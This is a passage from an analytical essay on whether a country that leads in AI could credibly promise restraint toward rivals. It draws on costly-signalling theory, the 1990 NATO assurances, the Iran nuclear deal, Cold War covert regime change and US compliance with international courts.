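A promise alone is weak evidence of a state's intentions, so theorists look for costly signals. Patell and Guest take four kinds from the political scientist Kai Quek. A state can tie its hands, for example by making a public promise that it would suffer for breaking. It can sink costs now, for example by mobilizing troops. It can take on installment costs, such as the upkeep of a foreign base, which it will owe later whatever it does. Or it can pay a reducible cost, which it can recover through its later conduct. Quek's example is a bomb shelter, whose usefulness in a war offsets the cost of building it. For a promise of restraint, the equivalent is a deposit that the state gets back if it keeps the promise.

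In their model, the leader sends a signal and the rival decides whether to attack. If the rival does not attack, the leader gains its advantage and decides whether to use it. The table applies the model to invented numbers. An aggressive leader would gain 100 from domination, each side would lose 30 in a war beforehand, and the rival attacks any leader that sends no signal.

| Signal | What the aggressive leader does if the cost is 20 | What it does if the cost is 110 |
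|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Promises, breaks the promise and nets 80 | Keeps the promise, since breaking it would lose 10 |
| Sunk cost | Pays, dominates and nets 80 | Still pays and dominates, since losing 10 is better than a war that loses 30 |
| Installment cost | The same as for a sunk cost | The same as for a sunk cost |
| Reducible cost | Forfeits the deposit, dominates and nets 80 | Behaves and recovers the deposit |

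If a state would gain 100 by breaking a promise and lose only 20, the promise does not restrain it. Sunk and installment costs, however large, cannot show that a leading state is peaceful, because an aggressive one has more to gain from avoiding an early war. The aggressive state would accept costs of up to 130 to be left alone, while a state with no wish to dominate would accept only up to 30. Any cost high enough to deter the aggressive state would therefore also deter the peaceful one. Gorbachev's troop cuts of 1988 were different because they gave up forces that an invader would have needed.

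Tying hands and deposits can work if they are large enough. In the basic model, leaders then make and keep the promise whether or not they are peaceful, so the rival learns nothing about their intentions but does not need to. Patell and Guest doubt, however, that ordinary audience costs are nearly as large as the gains from breaking the promise. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country seemed to benefit. Foreign governments punish a state by treating it worse next time, and a state with a decisive advantage may not care. Patell and Guest think such a state would lose something by ruling as a tyrant rather than prospering as an admired leader, but probably not enough to deter it.

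The type shift problem can also be illustrated with numbers. Suppose a rival would lose 100 if the leader dominated it, and only the leader's good intentions prevent this. If a war to avoid domination would mean a loss of 30, the rival will hold off only if it puts the chance of domination at 30 percent or less. A government that is benign now, but has a 10 percent chance of ceasing to be benign at each of five elections, remains benign throughout with probability $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$. The chance that it changes is therefore 41 percent, and the rival attacks. With three elections the chance is 27 percent, and the rival waits. The figures are made up, but they show how a rival could attack even if it fully believed an American president's assurances.

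Elections also give a bad government a chance to turn good again, an advantage of democracy that this calculation leaves out. But that chance comes too late for a country whose government has already fallen.

### Making domination impossible

The alternative to punishing a breach is to remove the option of committing one, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. The United States might build AI that lacks the abilities needed for domination, or AI that has them but refuses to use them even when ordered to. A rival that was sure of either would have nothing to fear from the systems themselves.

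But nobody knows how to make AI refuse reliably. The rival would also have to check that the systems it knew about were harmless and that no secret ones existed, which could mean tracking much of the computing power in the United States. A harmless system might still help invent something an ordinary army could use, or help build a successor without the restriction. Passing the restriction on to every later generation would be harder still. It would also be dangerous if the rule were wrong, because nobody could then correct it.

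*The Manhattan Trap* is more optimistic about inspection because it expects a superintelligence project to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI. However, it proposes that states verify that none of them is building superintelligence. That is probably easier than proving that a finished superintelligence will never be used as a weapon, and it would mean giving up the race.

For the near term, Patell and Guest suggest combining several weaker measures. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that set out how an AI system should behave. Presidents could appoint officials with a record of restraint, and Congress could take more control over the use of force. These measures would need careful drafting. A 2014 war powers bill, which never became law, covered combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or was expected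 to last, more than a week. An AI-run first strike might fall outside that definition, since it could involve no soldiers and finish in an afternoon. New rules for secret AI weapons could also alarm rivals, who might take them as a sign that such weapons were coming.

They then turn to more speculative mechanisms:

- **Escrow.** The United States would place something valuable with a third party and forfeit it if it attacked. Money works badly, since Washington could wait until it got the money back and then attack. AI chips are better. The United States could keep a large number in a country it does not control and use them remotely for as long as it behaved. The stake might still be too small, and an aggressive superpower might simply seize the chips, though their hosts could destroy them first.

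- **Active shields.** These are weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. They would have to make up most of the American arsenal, and neither side could be able to fool them about who had attacked. A missile that switches itself off over another country's territory is simpler, because it only has to know where it is.

- **Automatic degradation.** A first strike would trigger damage to the attacker's own assets, for instance by cutting the power to its military data centres. A false alarm could be disastrous.

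Patell and Guest admit that the United States is very unlikely to accept anything of this kind today, and are not sure that it should.

Their conclusion is more hopeful than this list suggests. If a rival is certain that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and wants to use it, making a believable promise is very difficult, though perhaps possible with great effort and technical breakthroughs. Real governments are less certain. With the same invented figures, if the rival gives even odds that such an advantage is possible, and even odds that the United States would get it if so, the chance of domination is $0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.41 \approx 0.10$, and the rival waits. If it puts both odds at 90 percent, the chance is about 33 percent, just above its limit, and cutting the chance of a hostile turn from 41 to 35 percent would be enough to make it wait. A rival may also expect to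 catch up eventually, in which case the promise has to last only until then.

This seems right, but the uncertainty may not last. If an American government gets close to success, rivals will see it, and the people who argue for a race tell everyone that winning would be decisive. A promise would then be least effective when rivals most need reassurance.

### The NATO assurances of 1990

Ikenberry argues that Soviet leaders accepted a united Germany in NATO partly because Western institutions made the West less likely to exploit them. Exactly what the West promised in return is still in dispute.

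In Moscow on 9 February 1990, Secretary of State James Baker asked Mikhail Gorbachev whether he would prefer a united Germany outside NATO or one inside it, with assurances that the alliance's jurisdiction would not move "one inch" eastward. Gorbachev said that any extension of NATO's zone would be unacceptable, and Baker agreed. The White House soon moved away from this wording. The treaty on Germany signed that September barred stationing foreign troops or nuclear weapons in the former East Germany, and did not mention countries further east. Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic joined NATO in 1999.

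The historian Mark Kramer's *The Myth of a No-NATO-Enlargement Pledge to Russia* (2009) argues that the talks concerned only German territory. Kramer found no promise about the other members of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet Union's alliance, which still existed. Joshua Shifrinson's *Deal or No Deal?* (2016) replies that states often rely on informal understandings, and that American officials repeatedly gave Moscow the impression that NATO would not expand while privately keeping the option open. Mary Sarotte's *Not One Inch* (2021) falls between them. In her account, Baker did suggest a bargain in which NATO would not expand east, but his president withdrew it. Gorbachev failed to get it in writing and signed a treaty that left NATO free to move east, in return for German money among other things.

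Sarotte's version fits the record best, since it explains both why Russians felt cheated and why they had no document to cite. NATO members have largely kept the written limits on troops in eastern Germany, but the unwritten assurance, whatever it covered, did not last once the balance of power shifted. In 1990 Moscow had hundreds of thousands of soldiers in East Germany and could have obstructed unification. By the time NATO invited new members in 1997, the Soviet Union no longer existed and Russia could do little more than protest.

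None of this refutes Ikenberry entirely. Roland's (2003) review of *After Victory* reports the book's argument that NATO grew more because it was a useful "sticky institution" than because of military need. From Poland's perspective, enlargement was strategic restraint, since Poland gained a voice in the alliance and a guarantee from its strongest member, while Russia gained neither. Institutions that reassure their members may not reassure outsiders, and may even frighten them.

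The case also suggests that keeping a promise is not always kinder. The new members wanted to join, and a firm promise to Moscow would have settled their future without their consent. An American promise to respect Chinese interests after winning an AI race could raise the same problem for Taiwan.

### The Iran agreement

In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to limit its nuclear programme in exchange for relief from sanctions. Iran had to carry out its main obligations first. It shipped out most of its enriched uranium, removed about two thirds of its centrifuges and filled the core of a reactor with concrete. International inspectors repeatedly confirmed that it was keeping to the limits. On 8 May 2018 Donald Trump took the United States out of the agreement and restored the sanctions.

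The government had changed while the balance of power had barely moved, which makes this an unusually clean example of the type shift problem. The reversal was also predictable, because 47 Republican senators had warned Iran's leaders in an open letter in March 2015 that the next president could revoke the agreement "with the stroke of a pen".

Audience costs did not stop the United States from leaving the Iran nuclear agreement. Trump had campaigned against the agreement, so leaving it fulfilled a promise to his own voters. The audience abroad disapproved but had little means of punishing the United States. European governments objected and set up a payment channel to keep some trade with Iran going, but large companies left the country anyway because they could have lost access to American banks by staying.

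The agreement did contain an automatic penalty, the "snapback", which Patell and Guest cite as a precedent for automatic degradation. If a participant complained of significant non-performance, United Nations sanctions on Iran would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. The penalty never applied to the United States, which had left the agreement first. Iran's main remedy for an American breach was to stop complying itself, as it began to do in 2019. Britain, France and Germany used the snapback against Iran in 2025.

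Defenders of the withdrawal from the Iran nuclear deal say that its limits expired too soon and left out Iran's missiles, and that Barack Obama never submitted it to the Senate as a treaty. The last point is fair, because Iran had accepted a political commitment and could have known how fragile it was. A ratified treaty might have lasted longer, though George W. Bush lawfully left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 after giving notice. The two cases are a small and unfavourable sample, since the United States has kept many commitments, including its guarantee to its NATO allies. They are relevant to AI because both were promises to adversaries, as any offer to China would be.

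### Promising to share after winning

Sharing requires more of a future government than the restraint that Patell and Guest discuss. A government can refrain from destroying another state by doing nothing, but to share, it has to keep granting access to its AI or paying out part of the proceeds every year, through every change of administration. It could keep a promise of restraint and still stop sharing. Ending access or payments would not look like aggression, and countries outside the coalition would have no vote on the decision.

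The open politics that Ikenberry relies on might not survive the race either. *The Manhattan Trap* warns that a race would have to be fast and secret, and that the people controlling a superintelligence could gain so much power at home that democratic checks stopped working. Foreign governments would then find it harder to see how American policy is made, and voters would find it harder to hold a president to a promise.

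If China led, its promises would face the same shift in power, with fewer open institutions to support them. That comparison does little to help the United States reassure China, which is deciding whether to allow an American lead in the first place. Chinese leaders can also consider Muammar Gaddafi, who was overthrown and killed after Libya gave up its weapons programmes.

In the earlier example, a leader can make its word more believable by raising the 20 it would lose by breaking it or lowering the 100 it would gain. Raising the loss would require deposits that no American government is likely to accept. Lowering the gain means sharing before the race is won: placing chips where others could seize them, giving other countries control over systems they depend on, or agreeing to limits that keep the lead small. These steps make a later betrayal less profitable, whoever is in office by then,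 but they also use up some of the lead, which Amodei wants to be as large as possible.

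## Covert intervention by democracies and the argument from regime type

Ikenberry and Fearon expected open politics and accountable leaders to make a democracy's promises more believable. People who want a democratic lead in AI rely on the broader idea that a state that answers to its own citizens will treat other countries better than a dictatorship would. The best evidence for this idea is the democratic peace, the finding that established democracies have almost never fought wars against one another.

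*Democratic Peace and Covert War*, a case study of American policy in Chile, distinguishes two explanations of this finding. The first, based on shared norms, is that politicians in a democracy are used to settling disputes peacefully and bring the same habits to their dealings with other governments. The second, based on institutions, is that public opinion and constitutional checks and balances make it hard for a leader to start a war.

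The democratic peace theory concerns only wars between democracies, so it is much narrower than the premise that democracy restrains conduct abroad. Michael Doyle, whose work revived the idea in the 1980s, thought that the features that keep liberal states at peace with one another could also worsen their conflicts with other states. Even if the theory is right, then, it gives China no reassurance. It also concerns only open war, whereas most American attempts to remove foreign governments during the Cold War were secret.

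### Counting secret interventions

For *Covert Regime Change* (2018), Lindsey O'Rourke, a political scientist at Boston College, searched American archives for every attempt to replace a foreign government between 1947 and 1989. She included a case only if she found at least three primary documents for it. She counted a whole campaign against a country as one case, so three American-backed coups in Guatemala in 1954 count once. She left out the Greek coup of 1967 and the Argentine coup of 1976, which many people blame on the Central Intelligence Agency, because she found no evidence that the United States took an active part in planning them.

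She found 64 covert attempts and six open ones. American-backed forces took power in 25 of the covert cases (39 percent) and in about two thirds of the open ones. The United States supported authoritarian forces in 44 of the 64 covert attempts, and tried to bring democracy to an authoritarian state in eight. In six cases the attempt helped replace an elected government with an authoritarian one.

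Eighteen of the 64 targets, or 28 percent, were democracies. Democracies made up 34 percent of the world's governments over the period (counting each country once for each year), so the United States targeted them slightly less often than random selection would have, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If shared norms had protected elected governments, the gap should have been far wider. Two thirds of the 18 cases involved meddling in an election rather than removing a government. That is a lesser offence, but it is still hard to reconcile with respect for another country's voters.

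O'Rourke's statistical analysis suggests that covert operations worked best against democracies, weak states and American allies. Armed rebels backed by the United States succeeded in only four of 35 attempts. In the 16 cases of election meddling, the parties it backed won about three quarters of the time, though many were already ahead in the polls. The openness that Ikenberry valued in democracies also let Washington interfere in the politics of its allies, including France, Italy and Japan.

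*Partisan electoral interventions by the great powers* (Levin, 2016) presents a dataset of cases from 1946 to 2000 in which the United States or the Soviet Union (later Russia) deliberately helped or hurt one side in a national election, in a way that carried a significant cost. Millions of dollars in secret American funding for a Thai party in 1969 count as an intervention, but election monitoring or a friendly photograph with a candidate does not. Levin found 117 interventions, 81 American and 36 Soviet or Russian. One or both powers interfered in about one in nine of the 937 competitive elections for national leadership held in those years, mostly in secret.

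These figures show that interfering in other countries' elections was a routine American practice, but not that the United States was worse than the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union controlled much of Eastern Europe through governments that held no competitive elections, so it had no need to interfere in elections there. Levin's sources also differ, since the American cases come largely from declassified files, congressional investigations and memoirs, and the Soviet ones from notes that a KGB archivist, Vasili Mitrokhin, smuggled to the West.

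### Iran, Guatemala and Chile

Three coups come up in nearly every discussion of the subject, because in each the United States worked against an elected government.

In 1953, American and British intelligence helped overthrow Mohammad Mossadegh, the Iranian prime minister who had nationalized the British-owned Anglo-Iranian Oil Company. The Shah then ruled with American support until the revolution of 1979. After the coup, five American companies received 40 percent of the royalties from Iranian oil.

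The CIA organized the removal of Guatemalan President Jacobo Arbenz in 1954. Critics have often blamed the United Fruit Company, an American firm with large holdings in the country. O'Rourke doubts that the company's interests were decisive, and she quotes the Guatemalan communist leader José Manuel Fortuny, who thought the Americans would have overthrown the government "even if we had grown no bananas".

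Chile is the hardest case for defenders of the democratic peace because its democracy was well established. Before the socialist Salvador Allende won the presidency in 1970, Henry Kissinger said the issues were "much too important for the Chilean voters to be left to decide for themselves". The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, reports that three days after the inauguration Richard Nixon told his advisers to undermine the new government behind a "very cool and very correct" public posture. Open hostility would have helped Allende rally Chileans against the United States. The Chilean military overthrew him in September 1973, and General Augusto Pinochet's dictatorship lasted until 1990.

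Lockhart argues in *How Effective Are Covert Operations?* that the CIA's interventions in Chilean elections from 1964 to 1973 were modestly effective at best, and that shifting coalitions among Chileans explain the results better. This reduces the American share of responsibility for what happened, but the American government's own records show its intentions clearly enough.

### How secrecy gets around accountability

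Defenders and critics of the democratic peace had argued for years about whether covert attacks by democracies on elected governments refute it. Downes and Lilley (2010), in *Overt Peace, Covert War?*, objected that both sides overlooked how many different theories the term covers. Secrecy affects these theories differently. Theories based on norms hold that democratic leaders respect other elected governments. They should do so in secret too, so a covert attack on an elected government is direct evidence against these theories. *Democratic Peace and Covert War* draws this conclusion from the case of Chile. Theories based on institutions rely on voters and legislators being able to punish leaders, which they cannot do for an operation they know nothing about.

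Suppose a president would gain 10 from toppling a foreign government but lose 50 if voters found out. Acting openly would leave him 40 worse off, so he wouldn't do it. If he acts secretly, with a one in ten chance of exposure, the expected penalty is only 5 and he comes out 5 ahead on average. Voters are just as opposed in both cases, but secrecy offsets the higher penalty that democracy imposes by making exposure less likely.

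Defenders of the theory argue, as *Democracy, Foreign Forces, and War* reports, that democratic institutions may have prevented open wars by forcing presidents to act covertly. Good Authority's *Why do democratic governments so often engage in violent covert actions?* similarly holds that democratic governments use open violence only when they think they can persuade their citizens that it is legitimate. An invasion of Chile would presumably have killed many more people than the CIA did. But governments of every kind have reasons to hide such operations. O'Rourke mentions the risk of military retaliation and the damage to a state's reputation abroad, and the Soviet Union was secretive too, though its leaders did not have to face voters. The ratio of 64 covert attempts to six open ones therefore does not show how much restraint came from democracy.

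The penalty may also be smaller than the theory requires. HKU Bulletin's *When Foreign Governments Meddle in Elections* describes more recent research by Levin, including surveys in which citizens of intervening countries, such as the United States, did not object to their own government meddling in elections elsewhere, even if another power had meddled in theirs. If the president in the example would lose only 5 when voters found out, he would not need to hide the intervention.

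Deniability may even make leaders more reckless. In *Roundtable 13-3* (Rovner, Grauer and colleagues, 2021), reviewers of O'Rourke's book found it odd that supposedly rational officials kept using a method that usually failed. Rovner suggests that leaders may knowingly approve operations that are unlikely to succeed if they can deny responsibility for the failures. Democratic leaders, who have more to fear from blame, would then find secrecy especially attractive.

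### What happened to the targets afterwards

Proponents of benevolent hegemony could accept all this and still argue that the interventions helped the target countries. O'Rourke compared countries in the ten years after an American covert attempt with other countries over similar periods.

| Chance within ten years of | No American attempt | Successful attempt | Failed attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
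| A militarized dispute with the United States | 5.2% | 5.6% | 50% |
| Civil war | 19.9% | 37.5% | 41.2% |
| Mass killing by the state | 16.5% | 45.8% | 61.8% |

A militarized dispute means a threat, display or use of force short of war, and a mass killing means the deliberate killing of at least 1,000 noncombatants. The raw figures exaggerate the harm, because the United States tended to intervene in places that were already unstable or hostile to it. O'Rourke therefore matched each target with two countries that were similar in characteristics such as wealth, form of government and previous wars. After matching, failed attempts were still associated with a higher risk of all three outcomes, but successful attempts no longer had a statistically significant effect. She also found no consistent effect on how democratic the targets became. Matching cannot account for everything that led Washington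 to choose one country over another, so some of the remaining association may reflect conflict that would have happened anyway. However, arming rebels can cause or prolong a civil war fairly directly.

The operations brought little benefit to the United States either. About half of the governments that came to power this way later fell to a coup, assassination, war or revolution. O'Rourke explains that a new leader faces the same domestic pressures that made the old one defy Washington. He can give in to them and disappoint his sponsor, or resist them and look like a puppet. The exceptions included American help for moderate and right-wing parties in postwar Italy, France and Japan, which had few bad consequences for Washington.

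Realists predict that a hegemon will demand more from others once it can, so it also matters whether the United States profited commercially from its interventions. Berger, Easterly and colleagues (2013), in *Commercial Imperialism?*, compared countries' trade before and after CIA interventions. O'Rourke's notes on their data describe 26 operations that installed a leader and then supported him, and 35 that helped an existing government stay in power. The countries' imports from the United States rose sharply after the interventions, but their exports to the United States did not.

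The increase in American sales was concentrated in industries where the United States had a comparative disadvantage, meaning goods that other countries were relatively better at making. If trade between the two countries had simply become cheaper, American firms should have gained most in the industries where they were strongest. Berger and colleagues found that the extra sales came through direct purchases by foreign governments, and they ruled out American loans and grants as the explanation. It looks as though governments that depended on Washington bought American goods when they would otherwise have bought from other countries or not at all.

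Ćorić (2016), in *CIA Interventions, Tariff Changes, and Trade During the Cold War*, repeated the test with different data and confirmed most of the results, but thought the rise in imports could have another explanation. O'Rourke found no significant effect on trade in her own cases, but her dataset is quite different. She included failures and left out most efforts to keep a friendly government in power, which make up more than half of the other sample. The two findings could both be right, because a ruler who needs continuing help is also the one most likely to give commercial benefits in return. A rise in imports does not show that officials intervened to sell things, and O'Rourke thinks they acted mainly for security, with economic aims second. A hegemon that intervenes for security and then benefits commercially is close to what the realists described.

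### Is this a record of the Cold War or of democracy?

The most common defence, which has considerable merit, is that the United States was fighting a dangerous rival that did the same things or worse. Moscow funded communist parties abroad, and the United States funded their opponents partly in response. The Soviet Union also sent tanks into Hungary in 1956 when it tried to leave the Warsaw Pact. By contrast, when France left NATO's military command in 1966, the United States withdrew its troops from the country. Someone who claims only that a democratic hegemon is less bad than an authoritarian one can fairly point to that difference.

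The Soviet threat does not explain all the covert operations, however. O'Rourke uses a separate category, "hegemonic", for those that aimed to keep countries in Latin America and the Caribbean politically subordinate. She traces this strategy to the Monroe Doctrine of 1823, long before the Soviet Union existed. Not all the targets were left-wing. The United States also plotted against Rafael Trujillo, the dictator of the Dominican Republic, because it feared his rule would end in revolution.

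Some defenders of the democratic peace doubt that the targets were really democracies. Iran is a debatable case, since Mossadegh had moved to dissolve parliament through a referendum without a secret ballot shortly before the coup. Chile is much less debatable. The political scientist Michael Poznansky offers a subtler version of this reply in *Stasis or Decay?*, which examines why democracies would use covert force against one another. O'Rourke reports his answer that democratic norms did not restrain officials when they believed that doing nothing could let communists win an election. These officials may have expected an elected communist government to hold no further elections.

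Duck of Minerva's *Debating Covert Intervention and the Democratic Peace* (2015) recounts that the journal that published Poznansky's article invited a sceptical referee, Tarak Barkawi, to reply in public. In a passage O'Rourke quotes, Barkawi objects that American officials and democratic peace researchers alike took "democracy" to mean liberal capitalist democracy. This seems to me the weak point in any promise to protect democracies, including one made by a coalition built around AI, because the stronger state decides which countries count as democracies. Amodei would leave members in full charge of their own affairs, but the allies whose elections Washington influenced in the 1940s and 1950s were also in charge of theirs, at least on paper.

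### Exposure and its limits

A better reply is that American democracy eventually exposed and corrected its own abuses. In 1975 a Senate committee led by Frank Church began investigating the intelligence agencies. It found that the National Security Council had vetted and approved only 14 percent of the CIA's covert actions since 1961. Church compared the agency to a "rogue elephant", though he later disowned the phrase. But according to O'Rourke, the CIA never attempted regime change without some form of presidential approval, so those attempts were the policy of elected leaders. Congress later tightened its oversight, and presidents had to authorize operations more specifically.

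Exposure seems to have deterred new attempts for a while. O'Rourke lists none that began between 1976 and 1978, although détente with the Soviet Union may have helped. But about a quarter of the 64 attempts began in 1979 or later. Some of these supported democrats, including the Polish opposition and the Chileans who voted Pinochet out in 1988. In Chile, the United States thus helped end a dictatorship whose rise it had encouraged. Accountability also came too late for earlier targets such as Mossadegh and Arbenz, who had fallen more than twenty years before the Church Committee met.

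Known attempts at covert regime change have been fewer since 1991. O'Rourke mentions a covert programme to arm Syrian rebels from 2013 and a partly covert effort in Libya in 2011. She argues that the collapse of the Soviet Union made open intervention easier, so the United States had less need for secrecy. A larger share of American efforts to influence foreign politics also became public. The National Endowment for Democracy, which Congress funds to support democratic groups abroad, grew from $31 million in 1984 to $153 million in 2015, and its programmes became less confrontational. This shift to open intervention gives voters more say, but it doesn't show that the United States interferes less.

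American election meddling did not obviously decline in the first decade after the Cold War. Williams (2017), reporting Levin's figures, gives 18 American interventions between 1990 and 2000, or about 1.6 a year, compared with about 1.4 a year before 1990, though many more countries held competitive elections in the 1990s. One was in Russia in 1996. Levin told The Real News Network that Washington helped Boris Yeltsin because it feared a communist victory would reverse Russia's economic reforms and restart the Cold War.

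The small number of more recent cases is weak evidence because secret operations take a long time to come to light. Levin ended his original dataset in 2000 for that reason. In *Introducing PEIG 2.0*, Levin (2025) extended it to 2014 and searched the earlier decades again. The new version covers 25.5 percent more years and has 37.4 percent more cases, which would bring the total to about 161.

### When an operation needs fewer people

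Covert operations have usually had to be small. O'Rourke explains that overthrowing a powerful state takes more people and resources than anyone can easily hide, which is one reason so many attempts failed. In more than 70 percent of the American cases, someone at the time publicly accused the United States of interfering.

New technology has already loosened this constraint. O'Rourke argues that covert operations are far easier to organize than during the Cold War, because states can steal politicians' messages, release them through intermediaries and spread propaganda on social networks. Her main example is Russian interference in the 2016 American election, which reached an estimated 126 million people on Facebook. She also expected convincing fake videos of politicians. Jon Lindsay, another reviewer in Rovner and colleagues' roundtable, agrees that technology has made election meddling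 easier to attempt, though analysts disagree about whether it is likely to work. In an earlier study, *When the Great Power Gets a Vote*, Levin (2016) found that open interventions helped the favoured candidate more than secret ones did, so better concealment will not necessarily make an intervention more effective.

If AI lets a few officials do work that once took hundreds, a president can expect a lower chance of exposure, even if voters care as much as ever. Amodei worries that autonomous weapons would leave too few people able to refuse an order. The same concern applies to covert action abroad, where the people with doubts have also been potential witnesses. O'Rourke notes that CIA analysts and agents often expressed serious reservations about operations before their superiors overruled them. An AI system might do the same work without objecting, and a later Senate committee would have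 fewer people to question. Amodei proposes oversight by courts and legislatures, but this would help only if they learned of the operation.

Better concealment would not necessarily make the leading state look innocent. O'Rourke cites a 2008 survey of 17 nations in which 15 percent of respondents believed the United States government was behind the attacks of 11 September 2001. Real covert operations in the past make such accusations easier to believe. If a leading state had AI that could interfere in an election without leaving evidence, any losing party could plausibly blame it, and the state would struggle to prove it had not interfered.

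## Whether the postwar order was ever rules-based

The charter of the Organization of American States, which the United States and Guatemala both signed in 1948, forbids any state to intervene in another's affairs, directly or indirectly, for any reason. Six years later the CIA organized the removal of Guatemala's president, Jacobo Arbenz. Western governments say such norms and institutions have bound strong and weak states alike since 1945, and call the result the rules-based order. If rules did restrain the United States at the height of its power, that would be the best precedent for expecting them to restrain a country with a commanding lead in AI.

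### What defenders and critics claim

Ikenberry's *Liberal Leviathan* (2011) is the fullest defence of the order, and it claims less than critics often suggest. He agrees that American order-building grew out of rivalry with the Soviet Union, that the order was hierarchical, that many weaker states were clients, and that American conduct in Latin America and the Middle East was often imperial. But he argues that the Western democracies kept their dealings with one another open and loosely rule-based, and largely accepted American leadership in return for security, markets and a voice. In *The end of liberal international order?* (2018), he calls the United States the order's "first citizen", an unfortunate phrase because the emperor Augustus used it of himself.

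Graham Allison, in *The Myth of the Liberal Order* (2018), attacks a more sweeping view that was popular in Washington, namely that the order caused the long peace among the great powers. Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, attributes the peace to the balance between the two superpowers, followed by a short period of American dominance. Fear kept the superpowers from using nuclear weapons, openly killing each other's soldiers, or sending forces into each other's sphere of influence. It also led Washington to rebuild its allies. Without the Soviet threat, Allison writes, there would have been no NATO and no Marshall Plan, the American aid programme for Western Europe.

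He is probably right about both, but he also lists the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank as weapons against Moscow. Forty-four governments designed them at Bretton Woods in July 1944, when the Soviet Union was still an ally and sent a delegation. A government can also write real rules for selfish reasons, so the motive does not settle whether the rules bound anyone.

The order's defenders hardly contested Allison's point about peace. Lissner and Mira Rapp-Hooper called his article a useful corrective. Mazarr (2018), in *The Real History of the Liberal Order*, rejected the word "myth" but said he knew of nobody who held such an extreme view of the order's importance. Allison's rejoinder, Majalla's *The Truth About the Liberal Order*, quotes the political scientist Joseph Nye expressing a view close to that one.

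Patrick Porter's *A World Imagined* (2018), a paper for the Cato Institute, focuses on coercion. Porter accepts that the decades after 1945 were richer, less violent and more cooperative than those before. He objects that admirers leave out the coups, threats to allies and support for dictators that the United States used to keep order, as well as how it "upended, stretched, or broke liberal rules." He developed the case in *The False Promise of Liberal Order* (2020). According to ISSF's *Roundtable 13-7 on The False Promise of Liberal Order*, that book argues that the United States used the idea of liberal order cynically to pursue its own interests.

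John Mearsheimer's *Bound to Fail* (2019) dates the liberal order to after 1991, when the United States had no rival and could try to spread democracy and open markets everywhere. He defines any order as a set of institutions, which are rules that great powers devise and agree to follow. During the Cold War he sees a thin order that covered both superpowers, mostly on arms control, and a thicker one that each superpower built to compete with the other. He calls all three realist. Mearsheimer thinks the liberal order was bound to fail because nationalists resisted it, open trade hurt workers in rich countries, and China grew strong enough to end unipolarity.

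If Porter is right, Amodei's "eternal 1991" would restore the conditions in which the United States pursued its most ambitious projects abroad. He notes that the two decades after 1989 made up less than 10 percent of American history but 25 percent of the country's time at war.

People who call the order a myth may mean that it had no real rules, that it had rules but the United States was exempt, or that the rules held only inside the Western bloc. Hardly any scholar believes there were no rules. Allison considers the phrase "rules-based order" redundant because every order has rules, and thinks the real question is whether they are fair. A single case in which the United States gave up something it wanted because a rule required it would refute the no-rules claim. The exemption claim would be refuted only if the United States did this regularly, including when the other side was weak. The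 claim about the Western bloc fails if rules often held outside the bloc or failed within it.

### Nicaragua against the United States

By early 1984 the CIA was arming the Contras, who were fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government, and had helped mine the country's harbours. Nicaragua sued at the International Court of Justice, the United Nations court for disputes between states. The United States had accepted the court's general jurisdiction in 1946 and had promised six months' notice before ending that acceptance. Three days before Nicaragua filed its case, Washington announced that its acceptance no longer covered disputes with Central American states, with immediate effect. The court ruled that the six months' notice still applied. The United States then withdrew from the case and ended its general acceptance of the court's jurisdiction.

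On 27 June 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had broken international law by arming the Contras and mining Nicaragua's harbours, and that it owed compensation. Two days earlier the House of Representatives had voted to give the Contras another $100 million. That autumn the United States vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply with the ruling, and the General Assembly passed a similar resolution by 94 votes to 3. Nicaragua never received compensation, and a new government on better terms with Washington dropped the claim in 1991.

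The Reagan administration's legal argument was that it was defending El Salvador against rebels supplied by Nicaragua. The court found that some weapons had crossed the border but that this did not amount to an armed attack. Leaving the court because it was about to hear an unwelcome case is harder to defend, particularly since the United States had sued Iran there over the Tehran embassy hostages and won in 1980.

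This is strong evidence that the United States exempted itself from the rules, but not that it was worse than other great powers. After it withdrew from the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, Britain was the only permanent member of the Security Council that still accepted it. China likewise rejected a tribunal's 2016 ruling against its claims in the South China Sea.

### The International Criminal Court

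The International Criminal Court tries individuals for war crimes, genocide and similar offences. States are free to refuse a treaty, so the United States broke no rule by not joining the court. Bill Clinton signed the court's founding treaty in 2000, George W. Bush disowned the signature in 2002, and Congress then authorized the president to use any necessary means to free an American the court held.

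Washington mainly objects to the International Criminal Court trying citizens of countries that never joined it. The court claims jurisdiction over anyone who commits the crimes it covers on the territory of a state that has accepted its authority. Lawyers can defend either position, and American governments have taken both. In March 2023 the court issued a warrant for Vladimir Putin over crimes in Ukraine, and Joe Biden called it justified, though Russia is not a member. In May 2024 the prosecutor sought warrants against Israeli leaders over Gaza. Biden called that request outrageous, though Israel is not a member either.

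Michael Ignatieff, who once supported the idea of an American empire, described this pattern openly. In a passage Porter quotes, he wrote that being an imperial power meant setting the rules America wanted while "exempting itself from other rules", and he gave the court as an example.

### Trade rulings that the United States lost

The record is better in trade. The World Trade Organization (WTO), founded in 1995, could hear a complaint against any member without that member's consent. If the loser did not comply, the winner could ask permission to raise tariffs on the loser's goods or suspend other obligations towards it, up to a set value. Three countries or groups that won cases against the United States had the same legal right but got very different results.

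| Winner | Dispute | Yearly retaliation at stake | What the United States did |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Steel tariffs of up to 30 percent, imposed in 2002 | About $2.2 billion | Lifted the tariffs in December 2003 |
| Brazil | Cotton subsidies | About $829 million in 2010 | Repealed one subsidy, then paid Brazil $147 million a year and a final $300 million |
| Antigua and Barbuda | Restrictions on foreign online gambling | $21 million | Kept the restrictions and left the dispute unsettled for years |

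Porter counts the steel tariffs as evidence of American protectionism, which they were. But Bush lifted them within weeks of losing his appeal, even though this hurt him politically in steelmaking states he needed for re-election. The ruling was not his only reason, since American companies that bought steel had also been complaining. But the ruling did turn what might have been an ordinary trade war into lawful retaliation with an upper limit, and it gave him a respectable way to retreat.

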